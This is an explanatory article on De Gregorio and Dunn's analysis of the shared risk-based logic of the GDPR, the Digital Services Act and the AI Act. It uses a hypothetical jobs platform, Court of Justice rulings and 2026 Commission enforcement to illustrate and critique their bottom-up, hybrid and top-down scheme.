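# De Gregorio and Dunn on the shared risk-based logic of the GDPR, the Digital Services Act and the AI Act

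## What the article claims and the terms it uses

*The European Risk-Based Approaches: Connecting Constitutional Dots in the Digital Age*, by the legal scholars Giovanni De Gregorio and Pietro Dunn, appeared in April 2022 in the Common Market Law Review, volume 59, pages 473 to 500. It examines how the European Union regulates digital technology through the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Digital Services Act (DSA) and the AI Act, all of which link legal duties to the risk that an activity poses. De Gregorio and Dunn argue that the three laws make different parties responsible for judging risk but share one constitutional aim, an optimal balance between innovation and fundamental rights.

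De Gregorio was then a postdoctoral researcher at the Centre for Socio-Legal Studies in Oxford, and Dunn a doctoral student at the universities of Bologna and Luxembourg. The article had already won the journal's 2021 Prize for Young Academics, which Universiteit Leiden (2021) announced that November. When they wrote it, only the GDPR, which the EU adopted in 2016, was in force. The European Commission, the EU's executive, had proposed the DSA in December 2020 and the AI Act in April 2021, so the article discusses both laws as proposals. The EU adopted the DSA later in 2022 and the AI Act in 2024, both with changes.

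The GDPR binds public and private organisations that process personal data, especially the controller, which decides why and how the data is processed. It protects people's privacy and their right to data protection. The DSA binds providers of intermediary services, companies that transmit, store or publish what other people supply, from internet access providers to social networks and online marketplaces. It protects users from illegal content, other online harms and the unjustified removal of what they post. The AI Act binds the companies that develop AI systems and the organisations that use them. It protects health, safety and fundamental rights from the harm these systems can cause.

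One company can fall under all three laws. An example is a hypothetical jobs platform with 50 million monthly users in the EU that uses AI to rank the applicants for each vacancy. The GDPR applies to its processing of personal data, the Digital Services Act to its publication of employers' advertisements, and the AI Act to its ranking software, which influences who gets hired.

### Risk, risk regulation and risk-based regulation

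De Gregorio and Dunn define risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, a more technical sense than the everyday one of a possible danger. They take this definition from Raphaël Gellert's work on data protection. On the jobs platform, a leak of every applicant's medical details might be very unlikely but could still be a substantial risk because it would be so serious. A slightly unfair ranking that does little damage each time could also be a substantial risk if it happens daily. Anyone who manages these risks first has to estimate them, which is quantitative work, and then decide what to do about them, which is a matter of policy.

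Regulators can use risk estimates to pursue different goals. Citing the legal scholar Cary Coglianese, De Gregorio and Dunn list four: to eliminate risk, to reduce it to an acceptable level, to keep reducing it until the cost becomes unbearable, or to strike a proportionate balance between the risk and the cost of regulating it. They read EU digital policy as an attempt to strike this balance, and much of the article depends on that reading.

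De Gregorio and Dunn distinguish "risk regulation" from "risk-based regulation", two terms that writers on the subject often conflate. They take the distinction from Quelle's *Enhancing Compliance under the General Data Protection Regulation* (2018). Risk regulation is law whose purpose is to control a risk. Risk-based regulation is law that scales duties or enforcement to the level of risk. A flat ban on asbestos is risk regulation but is not risk-based, because every builder faces the same rule. A tax office that audits the most suspicious returns first works in a risk-based way, although tax law does not exist to control a hazard. A statute can be both, as the GDPR, the Digital Services Act and the AI Act are.

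De Gregorio and Dunn report that Quelle's definition of risk-based regulation concerns enforcement. They also apply the idea to the duties themselves, so that a riskier activity carries heavier obligations whether or not anyone inspects it. They contrast this with "command and control", in which the state sets one rule for everybody and a firm either complies or breaks it.

Risk regulation in Europe first developed to deal with industrial hazards to health and the environment. De Gregorio and Dunn date its growing role in EU digital policy from the Digital Single Market Strategy, the Commission's 2015 plan for a common online market.

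### From bottom-up to top-down

In a bottom-up approach the regulated organisation assesses the risk and chooses the safeguards. In a top-down approach the law itself fixes the categories of risk and the duties that follow. De Gregorio and Dunn put the GDPR at the bottom-up end of a spectrum and the AI Act at the top-down end, with the DSA between them as a hybrid. At a workshop in Amsterdam in June 2022 they presented a shorter companion paper, partly in answer to commentators who doubted that the AI Act was risk-based at all. There Dunn and De Gregorio, in *The Ambiguous Risk-Based Approach of the Artificial Intelligence Act*, reduced the scheme to a table:

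| | Bottom-up (GDPR) | Hybrid (DSA) | Top-down (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who assesses the risk** | The regulated organisation | The lawmaker and the regulated organisation | The lawmaker |
| **Discretion for the organisation** | Wide | Moderate | Limited |
| **Goal** | Optimal balance (proportionality) | Optimal balance (proportionality) | Optimal balance (proportionality) |

Under the GDPR, the operator of the jobs platform must judge how much risk its ranking poses to applicants, write an impact assessment if the risk looks high, and choose safeguards. The DSA sorts services into tiers in advance and puts the platform in the top tier because of its size, but the operator must still assess the risks of the service and choose countermeasures. The draft AI Act classed recruitment software as high-risk by naming it in a list, regardless of the operator's opinion, and imposed a long set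 of requirements.

In this scheme, discretion comes with accountability, the duty to comply and to be able to prove it. A controller that may choose its own safeguards has to answer for that choice, and accountability decreases as the law makes more of the choices itself. Dunn and De Gregorio make the same point about due diligence, a standard of care they take from international law, where it describes a state's duty to manage risks within its jurisdiction. They find it weaker in the draft AI Act than in the GDPR and the Digital Services Act, because providers mostly have to be diligent in carrying out measures that someone else has selected.

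The positions on the spectrum are matters of degree. The draft AI Act also required providers of high-risk systems to run their own risk management system, with some freedom over the measures. De Gregorio and Dunn concede this but call the remaining freedom residual. Only the goal is the same in every column of the table, and the thesis rests on that shared goal.

### The thesis and digital constitutionalism

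De Gregorio and Dunn start from the concern that the GDPR, the Digital Services Act and the AI Act handle risk in three different ways, though all three come from the same legislature. They warn that this variety could fragment EU law and so harm the single market and constitutional principles, above all the rule of law. A company like the jobs platform would have to work out its own risks for one regulator and accept a ready-made classification from another.

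De Gregorio and Dunn argue that the three laws share a purpose but pursue it by different methods. Each law tries to protect fundamental rights without stifling the economic freedom that drives innovation. The laws differ in who weighs these interests, which is the controller under the GDPR, the legislature and then the platform under the DSA, and mainly the Commission under the AI Act. De Gregorio and Dunn treat risk as a proxy for a kind of balancing that is already familiar in European constitutional law and that, they say, runs through the whole constitutional order. The European Convention on Human Rights and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights both forbid using any freedom, including economic freedom, to destroy other people's rights. The legal test is proportionality, the principle that a measure must not burden people or firms more than its aim requires. De Gregorio and Dunn use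 "optimal balance" and "proportionality" almost interchangeably, including in the table.

De Gregorio and Dunn argue that the movement from bottom-up to top-down follows a shift in EU digital policy from a liberal outlook, which aimed mostly at growing the market, to a constitutional one, in which the EU intervenes to protect rights and democracy. De Gregorio had already described this shift in *The Rise of Digital Constitutionalism in the European Union* (2020). He attributed it to two causes: digital technology had put rights such as free expression and data protection under strain, and multinational companies had begun to perform quasi-public functions online. In the 2022 article, he and Dunn find a similar but slight shift in the Court of Justice's rulings on data protection.

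De Gregorio and Dunn say only that the change of outlook "seems" to be the ultimate cause, and they accept that part of the difference has a more mundane explanation. The Commission's justice department steered the GDPR, its technology department developed most of the DSA and the AI Act, and new commissioners took office in between.

In this history, the GDPR's aim belongs to the constitutional phase, since its opening recitals put individual rights where the 1995 directive it replaced had put the circulation of data. But De Gregorio and Dunn still see its method as liberal, because it leaves the balancing to the organisations it regulates.

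"Constitutional" here refers to digital constitutionalism, the view that constitutional values should limit both public and private power over digital technology. Constitutions traditionally restrain the state, so applying their values to private power is new. But a video platform that deletes a clip also interferes with someone's freedom of expression, under rules its users never voted on. De Gregorio developed the idea at length in a 2022 book, *Digital Constitutionalism in Europe*. According to the summary in Grozdanovski's *From Classic to Digital Constitutionalism* (2025), the book distinguishes powers that lawmakers delegate to companies from powers that companies assume by writing the rules for their own users. One of the book's examples of delegated power is a controller weighing its business interests against people's rights in an impact assessment. This helps to explain why De Gregorio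 and Dunn associate a more top-down law with a more constitutional policy, since such a law takes back some of the power that the GDPR had delegated to companies.

Digital constitutionalism is a broad concept. Celeste (2019) observed in *Digital constitutionalism* that existing scholarship offered no unified picture of it. In his review of De Gregorio's book, Grozdanovski says it defines the term "generically", as "an expression of different constitutional approaches to digital technologies". He does not count this against the book, whose foundations he considers robust, and he commends De Gregorio for starting with the power of the platforms when most of the field had started with the risks of the technology.

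### Optimal and maximal precautions

The word "optimal" comes from the Harvard law professor Adrian Vermeule. In *The Constitution of Risk* (2014), he treats constitutions as devices for managing political risks, including coups, tyranny, corrupt officials and the oppression of minorities. He calls these second-order risks because they arise from how a constitution designs institutions and distributes power. Ordinary policy deals with first-order risks, such as floods, pollution or financial crashes.

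Vermeule contrasts two attitudes to political risk. Precautionary constitutionalism fixes on one danger, usually the abuse of government power, and builds the strongest possible safeguard against it. Optimizing constitutionalism weighs all the relevant risks, including those that the safeguard creates. His recurring example is the early American quarrel over standing armies. A ban on armies in peacetime would protect citizens from their own government, but it would also leave them open to invasion, and an invader could destroy their liberty just as thoroughly. Vermeule, in *Optimizing Constitutionalism*, the book's second chapter, takes the general rule from Jonathan Wiener, a scholar of risk regulation. A regulator should choose the precaution that maximises

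ΔTR − ΔCR,

where ΔTR is the reduction in the target risk and ΔCR the increase in countervailing risks. A maximal precaution looks only at ΔTR. If the jobs platform had to have a person read every application twice, unfair rankings might become rarer, but small employers might no longer be able to afford the service, and the formula counts both.

Vermeule says that his approach does not require cost-benefit analysis in money, that violations of rights can themselves count as bad consequences, and that there are often rights on both sides of a question. For instance, checking the platform's ranking for racial bias may require collecting data on applicants' ethnicity, which sets equality against privacy. He also leaves voters free to depart from the optimum, as long as they do so knowingly.

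De Gregorio and Dunn use Vermeule's contrast to describe all three EU laws. In their reading, the EU looks for precautions that avoid constraining companies too much, rather than minimising digital risk regardless of the consequences. This stretches Vermeule's idea, since he separates the political risks he discusses from environmental, market and technological ones. De Gregorio and Dunn acknowledge this in a footnote to the workshop paper, saying that the contrast can apply to every type of risk. The same paper also blurs Vermeule's distinction between political and other risks by defining precautionary constitutionalism as rejecting new technologies until someone shows them to be safe. In Vermeule's opening chapter, *Precautionary Constitutionalism*, that formula describes ordinary safety regulation, such as the licensing of drugs and nuclear plants.

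Applying optimal precautions to technology is a smaller stretch than it looks, because the idea came from regulation. Vermeule says openly that he took his method from the regulation of health, safety and the environment. De Gregorio and Dunn take a less familiar step when they call ordinary legislation on technology a form of constitutionalism, which requires the premise that companies now hold power of a constitutional kind. If they do, choosing whether the company or the legislature judges risk is itself a decision about how to allocate power, which is quite close to Vermeule's subject.

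Vargas and De Gregorio later argued, in *The Transformation of Risk Regulation* (2025), that EU digital policy is diverging from the roots of European risk regulation, especially the precautionary principle. Regulators of chemicals or food traditionally looked to scientific evidence. Vargas and De Gregorio argue that in digital policy the EU increasingly measures risk against fundamental rights and democracy.

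## How the GDPR leaves the judgement of risk to the organisation

The GDPR has applied since May 2018, and the provisions that De Gregorio and Dunn analysed still read as they did in 2022. Its six principles require a controller, for example, to have a legal basis for processing personal data, collect no more than it needs and keep the data secure. Article 5(2) makes the controller accountable for all six.

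Article 24 ties this duty to risk. A controller must take "appropriate technical and organisational measures", and what is appropriate depends on the nature, scope, context and purposes of the processing, and on how likely and severe the harm to people could be. The same principles bind a village choir with a list of phone numbers and a hospital with a million patient files, but the hospital has to do far more to meet them. Article 25, on data protection by design, requires the controller to build in safeguards both when it chooses a system and when it runs one, but lets it take the cost into account.

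Article 35 requires a data protection impact assessment before any processing that is likely to pose a high risk to people's rights. The assessment must describe the processing and its purposes, examine whether the processing is necessary and proportionate to those purposes, assess the risks to the people concerned, and set out the measures planned in response. If the risk would remain high despite those measures, Article 36 requires the controller to consult the national data protection authority before starting the processing. The authority has eight weeks, or fourteen in complex cases, to give written advice if it thinks the plan would break the law. It can also forbid the processing.

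### An impact assessment for the jobs platform

The operator of the hypothetical jobs platform would first ask whether it needs an assessment. Article 35(3) always requires one for systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with a significant effect on them. A ranking that determines which applicants an employer looks at is close enough to this that a prudent operator would do the assessment. Next, it would list the data the software uses and ask whether the ranking needs all of it. Photographs and dates of birth probably serve no legitimate purpose, so the operator can remove them before it measures any risk.

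Suppose the platform handles 2 million applications a month. Tests show that the software marks down people with career gaps, many of them women returning from parental leave, and that this wrongly lowers the ranking of one application in a hundred. That makes 240,000 unfair rankings a year. Suppose also that 300,000 applicants have disclosed a medical condition to ask for adjustments at interview, and that the security team puts the yearly chance of a leak at one in 200. On average, that exposes 1,500 people a year. Counted this way, the ranking problem is 160 times larger than the leak risk.

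The harms differ in severity, however. A person ranked lower may lose an interview, while a published diagnosis can affect a person for life. The GDPR does not prescribe a method for scoring or comparing these harms, so the operator has to decide how many lost interviews are as serious as one exposed diagnosis.

The operator might reasonably rate both risks as high and treat them differently. Because the unfair rankings are frequent, it tries to make them less likely by stopping the software from using career gaps, comparing the results for men and women every month, and letting applicants ask for a human review. A leak is already unlikely, so the operator encrypts the medical notes separately and deletes them when a vacancy closes, to limit the damage if one happens. An intruder might then find 20,000 records instead of 300,000.

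If the monthly comparison would probably still show women ranked lower for reasons unrelated to the job, the operator would have to consult the authority or give up the ranking. But the operator judges whether the remaining risk is high, and the GDPR does not require it to publish the assessment. In practice, a controller that rates its own risks too low may never have to consult the authority.

### Discretion and liability

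De Gregorio and Dunn use Gellert's phrase "responsibilization of the regulatee" for this arrangement, in which the organisation has to run its own risk management and answer for the results. They also borrow Quelle's term "compliance 2.0" for compliance that fits the measures to people's rights instead of following a checklist. Two controllers can therefore take quite different measures and both comply.

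This freedom comes with liability. De Gregorio and Dunn say that a controller who cannot prove that its measures were sufficient will be liable for damages, which is slightly too strong, since Article 82 compensates only people who have suffered damage from an infringement. But an authority can fine a controller even if nobody has suffered damage. The maximum fine for skipping a required impact assessment is €10 million or 2% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

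The Court of Justice of the EU clarified this arrangement in December 2023, in *VB v Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite*, case C-340/21. Hackers had broken into the systems of Bulgaria's National Revenue Agency, and personal data about millions of people had appeared online (Court of Justice, press release, *Cybercrime*, 2023). One of those people sued the agency, fearing misuse of the data. The Court held that such fear can count as damage. It also held that a breach does not in itself show that the controller's security was inadequate, because the GDPR sets up a system to manage risk rather than eliminate it. Porcedda (2024) describes the GDPR the same way in the title of her commentary, *The GDPR as a cyber risk management system*.

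This supports De Gregorio and Dunn's view that the EU is not trying to remove digital risk regardless of the consequences. However, the Court limited the controller's freedom. According to the summary by the law reporters ICLR, a controller has "some discretion" in choosing security measures, but a national court must be able to evaluate the controller's assessment by examining concretely how likely and severe the risks are and whether the measures suit them. *A Closer Look at the GDPR’s Security Requirements* (2024), a case note, stresses that the controller bears the burden of proof. If hackers published the jobs platform's medical notes, the operator would have to prove that its security had been appropriate, and its impact assessment would probably be important evidence.

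### Rights and degrees of risk

While the EU was drafting the GDPR, there was concern that controllers who set their own level of protection would put corporate interests before those of citizens. De Gregorio and Dunn cite Gellert's book *The Risk-Based Approach to Data Protection* (2020) on this point. Risk analysis also fits poorly with a regime based on rights. Orla Lynskey, in *The Foundations of EU Data Protection Law* (2015), described the EU regime as rights-based, meaning that it gives rights to individuals and expresses a fundamental right. Processing under such a regime is either legal or illegal, whereas risk analysis deals in degrees and is concerned, in Gellert's words, with "how much risk one can take", so an applicant could fairly object that a company should not be able to respect her rights only in part.

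De Gregorio and Dunn accept that the resulting obligations are uneven. They justify this because the obligations result from a balancing test, guided by proportionality, that the controller carries out under the principle of accountability. In their view, proportionality also obliges the controller to weigh every risk and respond adequately.

This explains why duties may differ between controllers, but it does not show that people's rights can stay the same while the duties vary. The individual rights that De Gregorio and Dunn list later in the article provide a better answer. The rights of access, rectification and erasure have no risk threshold, so a person can demand a copy of her data from a harmless service as well as a dangerous one. The law was never wholly binary either. Under Article 6(1)(f), a controller may process data for a legitimate interest unless the person's interests override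 it, and the 1995 directive already contained a similar test.

The objection is harder to answer where a right depends on a protective measure. An applicant is entitled to security appropriate to the risk. After C-340/21, if hackers get in but the operator proves that its security was appropriate, she has no claim for inadequate security.

### Limits of the bottom-up label

De Gregorio and Dunn write that the GDPR does not establish any risk thresholds, but Article 35(3), which they quote in a footnote, comes close to doing so. Besides the automated evaluation that covers the jobs platform, it always requires an assessment for large-scale processing of sensitive data, such as health records or criminal convictions, and for large-scale systematic monitoring of public places. Under Article 35(4), every national authority must publish a list of further processing that requires an assessment,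 and it may publish a list of processing that does not. The French authority, the CNIL, includes profiling for human resources management on its list of processing that requires an assessment. Such lists resemble the AI Act's list of high-risk uses.

The GDPR also classifies some data as dangerous in advance. Article 9 forbids processing data about health, ethnic origin or political opinions, among other things, unless one of its exceptions applies.

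Still, the lists only determine when a controller must carry out an assessment. The controller estimates the risk and chooses the safeguards, so "bottom-up" fairly describes who makes the first judgement. The term fits the later stages less well, because an authority can reject the controller's conclusions and, since C-340/21, a court has to examine the substance of the controller's security measures.

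### From Google Spain to Schrems II

De Gregorio and Dunn cite the Court of Justice's rulings as evidence that constitutional thinking drives EU digital policy. In *Google Spain* (2014), Mario Costeja González wanted Google searches for his name to stop showing old newspaper notices about the auction of his property for debt. The Court held that a search engine is a controller and must examine such requests itself. De Gregorio and Dunn see this as an early form of the GDPR's bottom-up approach, because it left Google to balance a person's privacy against the public's interest in information.

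They contrast it with two cases that began with complaints by the Austrian activist Max Schrems about Facebook's transfers of data to the United States. In *Schrems I* (2015) and *Schrems II* (2020) the Court struck down the Commission decisions behind two transfer schemes, Safe Harbour and Privacy Shield. De Gregorio and Dunn conclude that the Court "arguably" shifted slightly from a bottom-up to a top-down perspective.

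The judgments fit this account poorly. De Gregorio and Dunn say the Court invalidated both schemes because they did not fully comply with the principles of the GDPR, but it decided *Schrems I* in October 2015, six months before the EU adopted the GDPR. In that case it applied the 1995 directive, read in the light of the Charter of Fundamental Rights. *Google Spain* was also decided under that directive.

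*Schrems I* is also a weak example of balancing. The Charter allows proportionate limits on a right only if they respect its essence. The Court found that giving public authorities general access to the content of people's communications compromised the essence of the right to private life, so it had no balancing to do. De Gregorio and Dunn acknowledge in a footnote that this core of the right "cannot be negotiated nor balanced with other interests". They could reply that a search for the best balance can have fixed limits. *Schrems II* is a better example for them because the Court relied partly on proportionality and found that American surveillance went beyond what was strictly necessary.

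*Schrems II*, however, supports both a top-down and a bottom-up view of who decides. The Court upheld standard contractual clauses, the model terms that the Commission publishes for sending data abroad, but required the exporter to check whether the law of the destination country allows the recipient to comply with them. If it does not, the exporter must add safeguards or stop the transfer. This bottom-up judgement is harder than Google's because a company has to evaluate a foreign state's surveillance law.

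The chronology also offers little evidence of a trend over time. The Court struck down an entire directive on the retention of communications data in *Digital Rights Ireland*, five weeks before *Google Spain*. No company could have decided the Schrems cases, since only the Court of Justice can declare an EU act invalid. The rulings suggest that the Court assigns the balancing according to the type of question before it.

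### The Digital Omnibus

The Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify EU digital laws. The promised saving is €5 billion by 2029, according to Rijo (2026) in *Explaining Digital Omnibus*. Two of the GDPR changes concern duties that depend on risk.

At present, a controller must report a data breach to the authority within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. The Commission proposes to require a report only when a high risk is likely, and to allow 96 hours. If the jobs platform leaked a list of email addresses, it might have to report the leak today but not under the proposal. The Commission would also replace the national lists for impact assessments with EU-wide lists showing which processing needs an assessment and which does not. The European Data Protection Board, which brings the national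 authorities together, would draft the lists and a common template and method for the assessments.

The first change would leave more to the controller's judgement and the second would centralise the classification of risk, so the proposal only partly continues the movement from bottom-up to top-down. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, warned that the higher threshold for reporting breaches could delay the discovery of systemic problems. It also feared that wider exemptions from impact assessments would leave controllers too much of the judgement of risk. The Commission maintains that it does not intend to weaken protection, according to the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a June draft that would amend fourteen articles of the GDPR.

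By then, the Council, which represents the member states, had moved away from some of the Commission's larger changes. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) noted with approval that an early compromise text appeared to drop the new definition of personal data and the restructuring of Article 22, which restricts fully automated decisions about people. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reported that the Council would keep the current definition of personal data and preferred national portals over the single EU portal that the Commission wanted for reporting incidents.

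Negotiations between the institutions cannot start until the European Parliament has its own position. Its members have tabled many amendments, and *Ranking*, by the privacy organisation noyb, analysed more than 1,000 on the GDPR and online privacy rules alone. In March the EU's heads of state and government called for agreement on the whole package by the end of 2026. In early December *Digital Omnibus*, by the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reported that the Parliament had paused its talks because of divisions within the centre-right EPP, its largest group.

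## How the Digital Services Act divides the judgement of risk

The EU adopted the Digital Services Act (DSA) in October 2022, and it has applied in full since February 2024. De Gregorio and Dunn found two stages of judging risk in the draft DSA. First, the legislature sorts companies into tiers and attaches duties to each tier. Then the companies in the top tier assess the risks of their own services and decide how to reduce them. The final law kept both stages but renumbered the articles and changed some of the duties.

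### The four tiers

The tiers sit inside one another, so a social network with 100 million users has the duties in every row of this table.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties added | Final articles (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Intermediary services** | Everyone the law covers, including internet access providers | Publish clear terms and a contact point; report on content moderation | 11–15 (10–13) |
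| **Hosting services** | Companies that store what users supply, such as cloud storage | Accept notices of illegal content; give reasons for removing material | 16–18 (14–15) |
| **Online platforms** | Hosting services that also spread the material to the public | Handle complaints; explain advertisements and recommendations; protect minors | 19–32 (16–24) |
| **Very large online platforms** | Platforms with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU | Assess and reduce systemic risks; pay for a yearly audit; give researchers access to data | 33–43 (25–33) |

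The draft had no separate category for search engines. The final law puts those with at least 45 million users in the top tier. The tiers are therefore not fully nested, because a search engine can have the heaviest duties without being an online platform.

De Gregorio and Dunn call the Act's tiers risk categories and say that the law itself makes a preliminary risk assessment. But the Act sorts companies by type of service and number of users, neither of which measures how likely or severe a harm is. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining VLOP*, calls designation as a very large platform a size test and says it implies no wrongdoing. The Commission has designated Wikipedia, while a forum where 10,000 fraudsters trade stolen card numbers would stay in a lower tier. Size is still a sensible proxy for risk, since the same fault reaches more people on a larger service. The EU's General Court accepted the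 threshold in November 2025, when it dismissed Amazon's challenge to its designation in case T-367/23, so a platform cannot leave the top tier by showing that it is harmless.

### Yearly assessment and mitigation

Article 34, which was Article 26 in the draft, requires the largest platforms and search engines to identify, analyse and assess their systemic risks. They must do this at least once a year, and also before launching any function likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The article lists four groups of risk:

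- the spread of illegal content;
- negative effects on fundamental rights, including privacy, free expression, non-discrimination and the rights of the child;
- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security;
- negative effects related to gender-based violence, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being.

The draft Act had only three groups of risk. It counted harm to civic discourse, elections or public health only when somebody had deliberately manipulated the service, for example with a network of fake accounts. The final text counts such harm whatever its cause, so companies have more to judge than De Gregorio and Dunn described.

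Under Article 34, companies must consider the severity and probability of each risk, the same two elements as in De Gregorio and Dunn's definition. Article 35, formerly 27, then requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks they have found. Companies choose these measures from a list that includes changing the design of the service, testing its algorithms and adjusting its advertising system. The final text adds that they must pay particular attention to how their measures affect fundamental rights. This is close to Vermeule's formula, which also counts the new risks that a precaution creates.

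Article 37 requires the company to pay for an independent audit of its compliance every year. If the auditor finds problems, the company has a month to adopt the auditor's recommendations or explain why it will not. The company must also publish the audit and, unlike a controller under the GDPR, its risk assessment, though it may remove confidential passages.

In the 2026 reports, the pornography site Pornhub and its auditor weighed the same risks differently. According to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026), Pornhub again refused to check the age of all its visitors, arguing that such checks would push people towards less safe sites and endanger adults' privacy. Vermeule wants regulators to count countervailing risks like these, but Pornhub also has a commercial interest in giving them a lot of weight. Its auditor, FTI Consulting,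 rejected the argument and rated the site non-compliant on the protection of minors for the second year in a row.

De Gregorio and Dunn call the DSA a "third way" between the GDPR and the AI Act because the legislature begins the assessment of risk and the companies finish it. The companies' discretion and accountability grow with the size of the service. An internet access provider has mostly fixed duties, while a very large platform must judge its own risks and answer for the result. De Gregorio and Dunn consider this reasonable because the largest platforms carry the most risk and have the resources to manage it.

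### Protection against excessive removal

A hosting company is not liable for illegal material that it does not know about. Once it knows, it keeps this protection only if it acts quickly, so a notice from a user gives it a reason to delete anything doubtful. De Gregorio and Dunn use the legal scholar Jack Balkin's term "collateral censorship" for the resulting loss of lawful speech. Under the draft Act, any properly completed notice counted as giving the company knowledge. Under the final Article 16, a notice counts only if a diligent company could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination.

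De Gregorio and Dunn see the complaint system, now in Article 20, as a safeguard against such losses. If a platform removes a user's post, the user has at least six months to complain free of charge, and the platform may not decide the complaint by automated means alone. The final law also allows complaints from people who reported something that the platform left online, so the system now also guards against insufficient removal.

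Suppose employers place 100,000 advertisements a month on the jobs platform and 1,000 of them are scams. A filter that catches 90% of the scams and wrongly blocks 2% of the genuine advertisements would block 900 scams and 1,980 genuine advertisements. If employers complain about a quarter of these genuine advertisements and the platform restores them all, 495 return and 1,485 stay blocked. The complaint system corrects only the mistakes that employers report, so the operator would still have to consider the other 1,485 when it decides whether the filter is proportionate.

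De Gregorio and Dunn also cite the complaint system as a key example of the autonomy platforms retain in reducing risk. It is an odd choice, because the law prescribes the system in some detail for every platform except those run by the smallest firms. The duties in Articles 34 and 35 illustrate that autonomy much better.

### The jobs platform in the top tier

The jobs platform has 50 million monthly users, which is above the threshold of 45 million. The top-tier duties start four months after the Commission notifies the operator of the designation. The operator must then examine, among other things, whether its ranking discriminates. The 240,000 unfair rankings a year in the earlier example suggest that it does.

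The operator first has to decide whether this risk is systemic, a word the DSA does not define. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, report other scholars' criticism of this gap and propose four criteria drawn from finance, nuclear safety and the study of complex systems. These are the scale of the harm, whether it is collective, whether it is irreversible, and whether it can spread in ways that are hard to predict. The ranking clearly meets the scale criterion. It may also cause a collective harm if most employers in an industry recruit through the platform, because an applicant whom the software marks down for one vacancy will then face the same obstacle at nearly every other employer.

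The operator could choose the same remedies as under the GDPR, but it would probably have to write two assessments. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) advise that a platform which identifies systemic risks is likely to need a data protection impact assessment too. They add that a recommender system's selection of content may itself be an automated "decision" under the GDPR if it has serious consequences for someone.

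### How the Commission reviews the companies' judgement

The Commission alone enforces the duties of the top tier. It can investigate a company, send it preliminary findings, hear its reply and then fine it up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

On 3 December 2026 the European Commission sent Meta preliminary findings about scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) describes millions of deceptive advertisements that had generated billions of impressions in the EU. The Commission found that Meta had failed in its duty to assess the risk because it had not properly judged how severe and probable the risk was. For example, Meta had paid too little attention to advertisements that use AI-generated images of public figures to promote false investments. The Commission also found that Meta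 had failed in its duty to mitigate the risk, because it had not adapted its detection of fake accounts and gave users inadequate tools for reporting scams. The risk had appeared, largely unchanged, in Meta's first four yearly reports. These findings are provisional, and Meta can inspect the file and reply before the Commission decides.

A case against TikTok is closer to the jobs platform because it concerns the design of a recommender system. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, describes the Commission's preliminary findings of 6 November about how TikTok's feed recommends similar videos one after another, including videos about sadness, isolation or body image. The Commission concluded that TikTok had not adequately assessed how the system's design could create or worsen this risk. By the same reasoning, the operator of the jobs platform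 would have to examine what in the software produces unfair rankings, not just count them.

The Commission has already issued fines under these duties. In July 2026 it fined the online marketplace AliExpress €550 million over illegal, unsafe and counterfeit products (European Commission, *Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act*, 2026). According to Retail Systems' *EU fines AliExpress €550m over illegal products on marketplace*, AliExpress had overestimated how well its systems detected illegal products and had assigned too few staff to review listings. In May the Commission had fined Temu, a rival marketplace, €200 million for failing to assess its risks diligently. In October it accepted Temu's plan to correct this, which includes "reliable metrics" to show whether its measures work (The Brussels Times, *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under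 European digital law*, 2026). Three weeks later it announced separate preliminary findings that Temu's measures against illegal products were inadequate (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act*).

These cases add a third stage to the two that De Gregorio and Dunn described. The platform first estimates the risk and chooses a remedy, but the Commission can reject both judgements. In the Meta case, the Commission also suggested remedies, including checking advertisers' identities and exchanging warnings with banks. Meta remains formally free to choose others, but facing a fine of up to 6% of its turnover gives it a strong reason to adopt the Commission's suggestions.

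### The delegation objection

In *Delegated Powers, Political Choices*, a post on the constitutional law blog I-CONnect, Palumbo (2025) objects that this system gives political choices to bodies that should not make them. The DSA requires companies to protect "civic discourse", which EU law does not define. A video platform must therefore decide for itself whether, for example, angry political clips damage civic discourse or are part of it, and how much free expression to give up to protect it. The Commission then approves or rejects the platform's decision. Palumbo makes the same objection to the AI Act's rules on systemic risk from general-purpose models.

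The legal argument relies on two limits to delegation. In *Meroni* (1958), the Court of Justice held that an EU authority may delegate only clearly defined executive powers, not wide discretion. Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets the legislature delegate rule-making to the Commission but reserves the essential elements of a law for the legislature. Palumbo concludes from the case law on both that the legislature must make the political choices, including how to balance interests in a controversial matter and when to allow serious interference with fundamental rights. For example, only the legislature may decide what powers coast guards have to detain people they intercept at sea.

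The argument is weaker for companies than for the Commission. A platform that decides which clips to recommend is running its own service, as it did before the DSA, and a duty to consider the consequences probably does not delegate any public power to it. The Commission exercises public power when it threatens to fine a platform because they disagree about what civic discourse needs. In the DSA's defence, the EU courts can review the Commission's decisions, and in 2014 the Court of Justice allowed an EU agency to ban the short selling of shares in emergencies. But the Court relied on the precise conditions that the legislature had set for such bans, and the DSA sets none for civic discourse. The AliExpress, Temu and Meta cases do not test the argument, since hardly anyone disputes that counterfeit goods and investment scams are harmful.

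The objection also affects De Gregorio and Dunn's thesis, which treats how the balancing task is shared as a question of method. If Palumbo is right, the EU constitution limits who may do the balancing, even if the result protects rights and innovation well.

### De Gregorio's later account

In a later paper, *The Transformation of European Risk Regulation* (European Journal of Risk Regulation, 2026), María Verónica Vargas and De Gregorio compare the GDPR, the DSA and the AI Act with older European law on chemicals, food and medicines. They find that private firms now assess the risks they create, because only the firms have the data and know how their systems work.

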